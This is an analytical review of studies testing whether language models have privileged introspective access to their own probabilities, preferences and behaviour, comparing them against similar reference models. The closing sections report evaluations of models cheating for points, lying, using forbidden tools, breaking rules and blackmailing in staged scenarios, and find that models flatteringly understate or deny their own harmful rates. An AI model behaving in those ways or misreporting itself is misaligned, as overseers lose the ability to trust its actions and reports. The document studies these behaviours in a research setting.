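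Without controlling for similarity, self pairs had a significant advantage only over pairs in the "other" category, of just .03 (p < .01). More similar models also fitted each other better. The correlation between similarity and fit was .32, so similarity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in fit. This correlation also shows that the reports carried some information.

In the regression that controls for similarity, a same-model effect would show up as negative coefficients for the other categories. The results for both experiments are below, with an asterisk for coefficients that differ significantly from zero:

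| | Grammar, 294 pairs | Grammar, all pairs | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fit to self | .135 | .383 | .353 | .390 | .160 | .176 |
| Similarity | .10* | .20* | .40* | .83* | .49* | .56* |
| Seed variant | .004 | −.017 | .012 | .013 | .012 | .020 |
| Base/instruct | .020 | .026 | .007 | .006 | .015 | .002 |
| Same family | .052* | .040* | .048* | .055* | .065* | .065* |
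| Other | .050* | .050* | .048* | .070* | .079* | .089* |

The first row is the sum of the regression's intercept and its similarity coefficient. No category has a significantly negative coefficient in any column. The coefficients for "same family" and "other" are significantly positive in all six columns, which is the opposite of what introspection would produce.

### Why distant models seem to come out ahead

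Despite the positive coefficients, a model's reports fit the model itself better than they fit "other" models on the 294 grammar pairs, by .03. The coefficient for these pairs is positive because the regression predicted a larger gap, given the difference in similarity. Its line for "other" pairs would reach .185 at a similarity of 1, whereas the self pairs, which have that similarity, average only .135. For the raw difference of −.03 and the adjusted one of +.05 both to hold, the average similarity of "other" pairs must be only about .2, so the regression extends the line far beyond most of them.

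Reports that reflect only shared knowledge can produce such a shortfall. Suppose there are two strong and two weak models, and the reports of all four have a correlation of .20 with what they all know. The strong models' direct preferences have a correlation of .90 with that knowledge and the weak models' .60, and the rest of each model's preferences consists of unrelated quirks. Multiplying these correlations gives:

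| Pair | Similarity | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | .81 | .18 |
| One strong and one weak | .54 | .15 |
| Two weak models | .36 | .12 |
| A model with itself | 1.00 | .15 |

A straight line fitted to the pairs of different models reaches about .21 at a similarity of 1. The self pairs average .15, so the other pairs get a coefficient of about +.06, even though no model is worse at reporting on itself. A model's similarity to itself is 1 because its quirks match as well as the common knowledge, but these reports contain nothing about the quirks.

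In the real data, size may separate the strong models from the weak ones. Song and colleagues also predicted fit from the sizes of the two models, and their coefficients for the 294 pairs imply a fit of about .20 when both models have 405 billion parameters and about .10 when both have 1.5 billion. When one model is small and the other large, the implied fit is about .09 if the reports come from the small model and about .10 if they come from the large one. If large models are also more like each other than small ones are, part of the apparent effect of similarity is due to size. The self pairs include the small models too, so their average falls below the line.

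Song and colleagues take the positive coefficients as a further sign that the models lack introspection. The example suggests more caution, because the same regression could hide a real same-model effect of about .05. The comparison between seed variants is better evidence because it depends much less on this regression.

### Word prediction: the same pattern in four kinds of text

Predicting a word might require less sophisticated introspection than judging grammar, so Song and colleagues repeated the analysis on sentences from Wikipedia and the news, nonsense sentences and random words. On the real sentences, the models almost always gave the original word a higher probability, and most of their answers also favored it. On the nonsense sentences and random words, their answers favored neither word overall.

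Even so, the answers about gibberish did not vary randomly from one item to the next. The average fit to self was .160 on nonsense and .176 on random words, about half of what it was on the real sentences. Larger models' reports fitted better in all four sets. The expected fit rises by roughly .13 on Wikipedia sentences and .24 on random words as model size goes from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some models can evidently report something about probabilities that no textbook or dictionary would give.

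The models' reports are apparently not specific to the model making them. Similarity predicted fit in every set (p < .0001), and no category had a significantly negative coefficient. Introspection should have been most likely to appear in the two gibberish sets, but the coefficients for "same family" and "other" were larger there (.065 to .089) than on the real sentences (.048 to .070).

These sets also show most clearly that the similarity coefficient measures more than similarity. If each model reported its own preferences plus unrelated noise, the coefficient would equal the average fit to self. On random words, the coefficient is .56, about three times the average fit of .18. Reporting skill may explain the difference, since model size also improved the reports most on random words. A steeper line predicts a higher fit at a similarity of 1, so the larger positive coefficients on gibberish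 may reflect differences in skill rather than a disadvantage in reporting on oneself.

### Seed variants: coefficients close to zero

The separate regression on the OLMo-2 models compares each model's fit to itself with its fit to the other OLMo-2 models:

| Test set | Average fit to other OLMo-2 models | Extra fit to self |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | .145 | −.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | .362 | .001 |
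| Wikipedia | .354 | .007 |
| News | .395 | .003 |
| Nonsense | .155 | .006 |
| Random words | .180 | .008 |

None of the differences is significant (all p > .25). Five of the six are positive, but ordinary similarity could explain that, because the comparison includes models of the other size. On the 294 grammar pairs, the models' reports fitted their own probabilities slightly worse than they fitted the probabilities of related models.

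This regression also explains the one negative coefficient in the larger table, the −.017 for seed variants on all the grammar pairs. Only OLMo-2 has seed variants, and the average fit to self on those grammar pairs is .363 for the OLMo-2 models, compared with .383 for all 21 models. Pairs of seed variants therefore fall about .02 below the general baseline whether or not OLMo-2 models can introspect, so the negative coefficient isn't by itself evidence of introspection.

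The OLMo-2 result is evidence against a large self-advantage but not against a small one. On random words, the difference was .008 with a p-value above .25, so its standard error is at least .007 and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about .02 or higher. Between seed variants with a similarity of .98, even perfect reports would give an advantage of only .02, and reports as noisy as those in the grammar experiment would give about .003.

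The comparison with the best reference models also tested models that were unlikely to introspect. These seed variants are base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues found that models of this size answered questions less accurately than larger ones.

### Large models: no effect, but little data

Song and colleagues repeated the main regression on models with at least 70 billion parameters and again found no same-model effect. On the 294 grammar pairs, the similarity coefficient fell from .10 to .03 and was no longer significant. The coefficients for "same family" and "other" changed from about +.05 to −.021 and −.015. Introspection would produce negative values, but these two were not significant either. The change also fits the explanation based on size, because this analysis leaves out the small models.

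The word-prediction results don't show the same change. On Wikipedia sentences, both coefficients remained significantly positive, at .073 for "same family" and .104 for "other". In the other three sets they ranged from −.025 to .055, and none was significant.

This analysis includes at most eight models, so its estimates are imprecise. On random words, even a coefficient of .055 was not significant, so its standard error was at least about .027. The analysis could easily have missed a real effect of .05. None of these models has a seed variant, and the closest available reference is a base or instruction-tuned partner. The analysis found no sign that introspection appears at 70 billion parameters, but it is much weaker evidence about large models than the full sample of 21 might suggest.

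### Informative but not privileged

Song and colleagues conclude that models' answers about language are informative but do not draw on privileged access to their own probabilities. In their view, a model answers questions about sentences using explicit knowledge, which is separate from the implicit knowledge it uses to write. If so, linguists who ask a model for acceptability judgments are studying its explicit knowledge, and its answers do not directly measure the grammar behind its writing.

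Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that another setting, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive one. They ask for more carefully controlled work before anyone attributes metacognition or moral status to language models. In the paper's online abstract, however, they write that "LLMs cannot introspect", which is a broader claim than their data support. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes the finding more cautiously, as a self-report advantage that similarity between models largely explains.

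Pasternak also points out that the conclusion rests on null results, and offers another explanation for the gap between answers and probabilities. A prompted model reads the sentence as input, while the sentence's string probability measures how likely the model is to write it. The model may not use the same knowledge for both, so prompts may test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production. The explicit answers would then reflect a real part of the model's knowledge of language, and linguists would have reason to study both. This explanation would change what linguists should conclude, but it would not change the finding that a model's answers fit a closely related model's probabilities about as well as its own.

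As of early December 2026, no one had published a rerun of the measure on open-weight models from 2025 or 2026, or a detailed critique of it. The closest studies addressed different questions. Pasternak used newer models but did not compare one model's answers with another's probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* found a raw self-advantage in newer models, but it tested predictions of behavior and did not control for similarity. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, studied models' reports about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is.

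*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether Qwen and Llama models can detect a concept that a researcher inserts into their internal activity. They often detected the insertion but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". A model could have this ability without being able to report string probabilities, or the reverse.

A rerun with newer models would be more informative. Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model answers Pasternak's forced-choice questions very accurately. If a model like it showed no same-model effect against a near-identical reference, poor question answering would be a less likely explanation.

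## Tests in which the models are trained to predict or explain

Song and colleagues match the knowledge of two models by choosing a reference model that is nearly identical to the target. A researcher can instead start with two quite different models and train the reference model on a record of the target's answers. If the target still predicts itself better than the trained reference model does, it may be using information that isn't in the record. The method requires only a model's answers and a way to fine-tune it, so it also works with some closed models. However, the reference model learns only what the record covers, and the target may have other information about itself that any nearly identical model would also have.

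### Training a second model on the first one's answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model about an answer it had not yet given. One question contained the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the model's response. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Asking for a property of the response keeps the model from simply continuing the sentence. Other questions asked whether a number the model would give was even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

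Binder and colleagues first recorded what each model actually answered, then fine-tuned it on about 30,000 questions about its own answers. These came from six kinds of task, such as completing Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries. The test used six other kinds, such as lists of animals, but asked about the same properties. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first model's answers:

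| Target | Accuracy of the target | Accuracy of the other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

The double difference, the average of the two gaps, is about 15 points. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the second model's lower accuracy. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. This was higher than the 31.8% in the main experiment but still left a gap of 13 points. The stronger models also kept their advantage on new questions from the six kinds of task used in training, where the record should have been most useful.

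Another of their results comes closer to Song and colleagues' measure because it concerns probabilities. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On such questions, training reduced the average error of Llama's predictions about itself from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. GPT-4o's average error in predicting Llama after training was 21.3 points. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so Llama must have used some other information to make its better predictions. But GPT-4o had no information about how likely Llama's answers were, so the training hadn't given the two models equal information for this comparison. Llama's advantage was also unclear for two of the other properties tested, including whether it would choose an answer with a certain ethical stance.

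### Access or similarity

Song and colleagues object that the two models differed in more than their access to the model being predicted. They had different training data and may also tend to learn different things from the same data, and Binder's team controlled for similarity only by fine-tuning both on the same examples. A version of Llama trained with a different random seed might therefore have predicted Llama's answers just as well as Llama did.

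If ordinary similarity were enough to make models predict themselves better than they predict others, they should do so even before the special training. Binder and colleagues found that most models without this training had no notable advantage in predicting themselves, although Llama 70B and GPT-4o had some. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the models without the training refused or failed to answer properly about half the questions, and the researchers counted those responses as wrong.

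GPT-4o and GPT-4 come from the same developer and are probably more alike than GPT-4o and Llama. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at 36.2% when predicting GPT-4, barely above its 35.2% for Llama, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. If similarity explained the whole advantage of self-prediction, GPT-4o should have come closer to GPT-4's own accuracy. This result weakens the objection somewhat but doesn't rule it out, because nobody measured how often GPT-4 and GPT-4o give the same answers, and sharing a developer doesn't make them nearly identical.

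Similarity and access could also both contribute. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*, in which it works out its answer internally and then reads off the requested property. The second model might simulate its own answer in the same way and use it as a stand-in for the target's. Suppose each model does this successfully half the time, and the two models' answers share the property on 65% of the questions. Ignoring lucky guesses, the target predicts itself with 50% accuracy and the second model predicts it with 32.5%, which is close to the result for Llama and GPT-4o. If the second model were a near-twin whose answers shared the property 98% of the time, its accuracy would be 49%, and the gap would shrink from 17.5 points to one. The target would have self-access in both cases, but the size of the gap would mostly reflect how different the models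 are.

A near-twin would thus produce a small gap whether the target simulates itself or relies only on knowledge both models share. Questions that the two models answer differently could distinguish these explanations, as with seed variants.

### Predictions that follow a change in behavior

One of Binder and colleagues' experiments comes close to that test. They fine-tuned a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed many of its answers, including answers to questions that weren't among the 1,000. The new training included no questions about the model's own behavior, so a model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

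On new questions where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. The old model serves as a reference model, and it is much more similar to the new model than Llama is to GPT-4o. To check whether the new answers were just easier to guess, Binder and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would do equally well for the old and the new behavior. The model still predicted its new behavior better.

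This is better evidence for self-access than the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about similarity. Claude's answers may have taught the model a general tendency, such as naming Asian countries more often, that affected both its answers and its predictions. Its predictions would then match the answers of any copy of GPT-4o given the same training. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a second copy on another 1,000 of Claude's answers. If each copy's predictions matched its own answers better than the other copy's on the questions where the two disagreed, a general tendency learned from Claude would not be enough to explain the result.

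Models had no advantage on some tasks. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a movie review. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model can't work out a whole story internally before producing its first word. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer after being asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on a record of Llama's behavior, was right 76.5%.

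Self-prediction training didn't make GPT-4o much better at other tests of self-knowledge either. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction. The exception was predicting its own next tokens, a task that closely resembles the training, where it scored 0.41 compared with 0.26.

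### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Binder and colleagues' models also failed to predict whether their own answers would be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict whether their own answers and other models' answers were correct, each time using about 10,000 examples from one target model's record. They tested every model in a group against every other, using models from five families with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The predictor was given the question and the target's name, and in some versions also the target's answer.

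When both models could see Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged whether they were correct with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since a model that knows the right answer can check another model's answer. When they hid the answers, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama.

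These last two figures are less informative than they look. Llama answers about 78.3% of such questions correctly, so a predictor that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. AUROC doesn't reward such guessing, and Xiao and colleagues report AUROC values for several of their comparisons. From these one can calculate the average double difference:

| What the predictor saw | Models | Self-advantage (AUROC) |
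|---|---|---|
| Question only | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | +.013 |
| Question only | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | +.009 |
| Question only | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | +.005 |
| Question and answer | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | −.017 |
| Question and answer | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | −.014 |
| No fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | +.029 |
| No fine-tuning | Five models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | −.009 |

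Most of these values are about as small as the variation between training runs. For example, Xiao and colleagues list two results, .719 and .730, for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from questions alone. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The records used for training mattered more than whether a model was predicting itself. A Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models, including its own, predicted its own correctness with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for one trained only on its own record.

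The values in the rows with answers may be negative because a model that gave a wrong answer based on a mistaken belief will probably still hold that belief when it judges the answer. A different model is more likely to notice the mistake.

These results don't rule out a small amount of private information. Xiao and colleagues averaged over all their test questions, including the many that most models get right, which could hide an advantage on some of the others. Ashuach and colleagues found that self-probes had an advantage on factual questions only where two models disagreed. They also don't contradict Binder and colleagues' positive results. A model could predict the second character of its answer by simulating that answer, but a model that is wrong about the facts can simulate its answer perfectly and still misjudge whether it is correct.

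### Explaining internal features

Unlike the other two studies, the experiments by Li and colleagues include a closely related model trained on the same data. Their *privileged access hypothesis* is that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Their main test uses *features*, patterns of internal activity that researchers extract with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. For example, a feature might respond to names of cities. The researchers inserted a feature from Llama-3.1-8B into an explainer model as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce a description such as "city names". A separate language model then rated how well the explainer's descriptions of 1,550 new features matched existing labels.

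The scores out of 100 were:

| Explainer | Score | Similarity to the target's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.1% |

The similarity column shows how closely each explainer's activity correlates with the target's along the same features. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, scores about six points higher than Qwen3-8B at explaining its own features, but the differences among Llama-3.1-8B and two related models are small and not significant. The target therefore has a raw self-advantage over a distant model, but there is no sign of a same-model effect.

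Li and colleagues also tested their proposed link between similarity and performance by varying how closely one explainer's activity matched the target's. Llama-3.1-70B represents text with longer lists of numbers than the 8-billion-parameter model, so it needs a conversion step. The large model scored 63.9 when that step started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the step to match the two models' activity. The explainer was the same model both times, so better alignment alone made up most of its deficit.

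This suggests a narrower meaning for "privileged access". Every explainer had access to the target's internal activity, which it received as input. It then had to interpret that activity, which is easier for a model whose own activity has a similar format. Qwen's similarity was nearly zero, but it may still represent the same information, because separately trained models can encode the same information in unrelated ways. Closely related models therefore share the advantage, and one can explain another.

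Training also narrowed the gap between Llama and Qwen. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama scored roughly 54 points (71% of its final score) and Qwen roughly 25 (35% of its final score). This gap of about 29 points shrank to six as Qwen learned to read Llama's activity. A self-advantage measured this way depends on how much training the reference model has received, so a single value is weak evidence of whether more training would remove it.

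Gemma-2-9B's instruction-tuned version explained Gemma-2-9B's features better than Gemma-2-9B itself did, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Li and colleagues think the skills gained from instruction tuning outweighed any loss of similarity. They didn't also test both Gemma models on the instruction-tuned version's features, so this result can't show how much either model gains from explaining itself.

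Li and colleagues found larger advantages on two tasks about the effects of a change. In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity while it reads "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether and how the answer changes. In the other task, the explainer predicts what the target would answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed a hint. These are the percentages of fully correct predictions:

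| Task | Target | Qwen3-8B as explainer | Llama-3.1-8B as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

The double differences are about 8 points for patching and 16 for hints. As in Binder and colleagues' main experiment, the advantage holds in both directions, but neither task included a near relative. Another result suggests that the models were partly simulating their own answers. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the patching task without showing it the replacement activity, it still scored 59.9 on its own answers, higher than Llama scored on Qwen's answers when shown the activity. Most of Qwen's advantage therefore didn't depend on reading the activity. It could have come from processing the same text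 and arriving at its own answer, which a near relative of Qwen might have done equally well.

### Random preferences and the nearly ideal reference

With a near relative, there is usually little for a target to report that isn't true of both models. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by creating the facts the model had to report. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. The options always differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character prefers the option with the higher total:

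total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where w is a weight and a is the option's value on that attribute. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height, and that two condos differ only in these. If the first has values of 0.9 and 0.5 and the second 0.6 and 0.2, their totals are 42 and 36, so Macbeth picks the first.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. The estimates correlated with the original random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

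The researchers then asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't work out the answer from their earlier choices. Their reports correlated with the estimated weights at .54 and .50. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only .10 and −.01. Common sense about what people want in a condo therefore explains very little of the result, as expected with random weights.

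The model without fine-tuning is a good control for common sense, but as a reference model it isn't closely matched to the tuned model. It had never seen the 5,000 choices, so it lacked the relevant knowledge as well as any access to the tuned model's weights, and it had no practice with this kind of decision. A better reference would be a second copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned in the same way on choices made with different random weights. Macbeth might favor high ceilings in one copy and low ceilings in the other. The two copies would share their original training, general knowledge and experience with the task, and would differ only in the preferences that the researcher asks about.

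Such a pair would also give a much larger gap to detect than seed variants do, because the copies' weights would be nearly unrelated. The random weights account for at least 70% of the variation in what each model learned, so leftover common sense could raise the correlation between the copies to about .3 at most. Perfect reports would then give a gap of at least .70, compared with .02 for two models whose direct preferences correlate at .98. Plunkett and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but their results suggest that each copy's reports would probably correlate with its own weights at about .5 and with the other copy's weights much more weakly.

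### A learned fact about oneself

Even a large gap between those copies wouldn't show that a model's reports are based on the weights it uses. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could change how the model chooses condos for Macbeth and separately teach it that Macbeth likes natural light. When asked about the weights, the model could then recall this fact without using the process that makes the choice. The other copy would have learned a different fact, so its weights would fit the first copy's reports poorly. Comparison with the reference model can't rule out this kind of recall because it removes only the knowledge that the copies share.

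Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have given the models a disposition to report the weights accurately as a side effect, and that they did not test whether the models introspect. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. Using fictional characters makes this explanation more plausible, because a model can learn what Macbeth likes much as it learns other facts about him.

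In their second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training raised the correlations to .74 and .75. This doesn't decide between the two explanations, because the models may have become better at examining their decision process or better at putting a learned fact into numbers.

Their third experiment used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. None had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models could not have learned these preferences from the 5,000 choices. Training on reports for the original characters still raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. But the weights were no longer random. Any similar model would have much the same idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and could report it equally well. The experiment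 prevents the models from reporting a fact learned in fine-tuning, but it reintroduces shared knowledge and has no near-identical reference model to control for it.

A researcher could look for a learned fact directly by also giving the second copy the first copy's choices, described as someone else's. If the second copy then reported the first copy's weights as accurately as the first copy does, the choices alone would be enough to produce accurate reports. A researcher could also change the first copy's decisions without further training, by altering its internal activity while it chooses and while it reports. If its reports followed the altered decisions, they would be hard to explain as recall of a fact learned earlier, provided the alteration didn't also change the stored fact.

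## The same comparison applied to behaviour, including that of closed models

With a closed model, outsiders can't read most of the probabilities, and they can't get a seed variant unless the developer trains and releases one. A researcher can still measure how often the model does something, ask the model to predict that rate, and check whether the prediction fits this model better than it fits others. Each part of the measure then has a substitute:

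| | String probabilities | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reports on | Its direct preference between two strings | How often it does something in a given situation |
| The report | Its reported preference | The rate it predicts |
| Test items | Pairs of strings | Situations |
| Reference | A seed variant or other close relative | Other available models, or a question about AI agents in general |

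In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar ran a large study of this kind on nine models from six developers, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of 12.

In one of their nine evaluations, a model answers multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is right. For each subject, the researchers measure the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. The model also predicts this rate, and the researchers correlate its predictions with the measured rates across subjects. The other evaluations measure accuracy on the same questions, cheating for points in an exam, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, breaking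 an airline's rules as its customer-service agent, handing the airline's customers over to a human, and blackmail and other harmful acts in staged scenarios.

### How much there is to know about a particular model

A string probability is exact, but a rate estimated from 20 answers has sampling error. If a model's true rate is 50%, a sample of 20 will typically miss it by about 11 percentage points. Suppose the true rates vary across subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 64% of the variance in the measured rates is then real and the rest is noise, so even a perfect prediction of the true rates would correlate with the measured ones at only √.64, or .80, which is called the *noise ceiling*.

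Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by simulating each measurement twice from the measured rates, correlating the two simulated sets and taking the square root of the correlation. They drop a model from an evaluation if less than half of the variance is real, or if the model never shows the behavior. GPT-5.5, for example, never used a forbidden tool in the test situations.

The *model-specific share* is the part of the real variance that other models' behavior doesn't explain:

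model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the target's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is .83 and c is .85, the share is .05. If r_pool is only .40, the share is .78. In the study, the share ranged from about .04 for accuracy, because models do poorly on the same subjects, to about .97 for breaking the airline's rules. Even a model's perfect predictions of its own accuracy would therefore add almost nothing to what other models' results already show.

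Blandfort and Pawar use these shares to rank the evaluations, not as exact amounts. The share depends on which other models are in the pool, and adding a near relative of the target would lower it. The share is probably also too high, because the simulation starts from measured rates, whose spread already includes noise. In the example with 20 answers, the simulation would put the ceiling at about .86 instead of .80. A model whose true rates matched the average of the other models would then seem to have a model-specific share of about .13.

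### The question about AI agents in general

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of .04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to .24. Blandfort and Pawar then showed them the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. This *generic-subject control* takes the place of a reference model. Knowledge that models share should help equally with both kinds of prediction, while a model's knowledge of itself should help more with predictions about itself. The generic predictions had a correlation of .28 with the models' behavior, so the models did not predict their behavior any better when asked about themselves.

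Blandfort and Pawar also took the other models' predictions about themselves and averaged them. This average had a correlation of .35 with the target's behavior. The results for six of the evaluations, ordered by model-specific share, and for all nine together were:

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Target about itself | Target about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
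| Accuracy | .04 | .43 | .40 | .62 |
| Cheating for points | .10 | .29 | .38 | .53 |
| Forbidden tools | .62 | .06 | .43 | .28 |
| Handing over to a human | .69 | .22 | .02 | .21 |
| Demographic bias | .76 | .26 | .26 | .29 |
| Breaking airline rules | .97 | .11 | −.09 | .24 |
| All nine | | .24 | .28 | .35 |

Averaging predictions reduces noise, so the .35 doesn't show that individual models predict each other's behaviour better than their own. If ten models' predictions each had a correlation of .25 with the target's behaviour and .45 with one another, their average would have a correlation of .35 with the target's behaviour.

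In the two airline evaluations, the question about the model itself did better than the generic one by .20, and the model-specific share is high in both. But this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because each model's correlation is based on only seven situations and other models' predictions about themselves did about as well or better.

Comparing models one at a time avoids the advantage of averaging. A model's predictions correlated at .27 with its own behavior and at .25 with another model's, a raw self-advantage of .02. The advantage was .09 among the six smaller models, but between −.01 and .03 for the three larger ones when compared with the smaller models' behavior.

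Most of the reference models came from different developers, and even the closest were only siblings, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Distant references normally inflate a model's advantage in predicting itself, so the small advantage found here is more informative. Suppose a model's predictions consisted of its own behavior plus unrelated noise, and the rates of two models had a correlation of .5. Predictions that correlated at .27 with the model's own rates would then correlate only half as strongly with the other model's, a gap of more than .13. The observed gap of .02 suggests that the predictions contained little beyond what the models share.

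The generic-subject control is weaker evidence than this comparison. A model asked about AI agents in general might work out its own answer and assume that others would give it too, so self-access could help it answer both that question and the one about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern when they showed models the knowledge questions and asked them to predict the accuracy of another, named model. The predictions correlated more with the accuracy of the model making them (.28) than with that of the named model (.21). The correlations hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the instructions so as not to address the model as "you". That rules out an effect of wording, but a model could still use itself as an example.

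Greater skill could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of other models' records than those models did. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models each read their own record and the records of the other five. The average correlation was .24 when a model read its own record and .25 when it read another's.

One result is more favorable to self-knowledge. With the other models' average behavior held constant, self-predictions made from the exact questions still had a partial correlation of .12 with behavior (95% interval .05 to .20), mostly because of demographic bias and abandoned answers. But partial correlations are biased toward finding self-access, and Blandfort and Pawar say a positive one isn't enough to show self-knowledge.

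### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself had a clearer effect on how high its estimates were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates to be higher than those of AI agents in general.

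A constant bias wouldn't affect a correlation, but the models often denied the behaviour altogether. When given only a description, every model predicted that it would never use a forbidden tool. The researchers score such constant predictions as a correlation of zero, so a low score can mean that a model withheld what it knew.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around the denials. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behavior raised the average correlation from .04 to .22. They also used a survey technique in which a respondent says only how many behaviors on a list apply, and so never admits to a particular one. In the four evaluations where they tried this, the average correlation was zero. Denial probably explains part of the weak result, but the answers that got around it matched other models' behavior about as well as that of the model that gave them.

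### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. Each model had to predict its bias toward saying yes, which is how much more often it endorses a behavior when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. This bias varies a lot between models, so knowledge they share helps little in predicting it. On 40 categories of behavior left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from .46 to .93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from .76 to .95 for Gemma 4 31B.

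However, the training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of .95 with its old behavior and .85 with its new behavior, so it was still partly describing its old behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behavior changed most, but the correlation they report for it is higher with the new behavior (.93) than with the old (.74).

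The training didn't produce general self-knowledge. For Gemma, the correlation between self-reports and measured demographic bias rose by .41. But the other models' average behaviour also predicted Gemma's better, by .12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The other evaluations showed no consistent gain.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior in the evaluations rose only from .18 to .19. Predicting one answer therefore seems to be a different skill from predicting a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model's internal activity while it reads a question already contains information about its answer, but that no single question triggers a representation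 of a rate. If they are right, their null result is compatible with Binder and colleagues' positive one.

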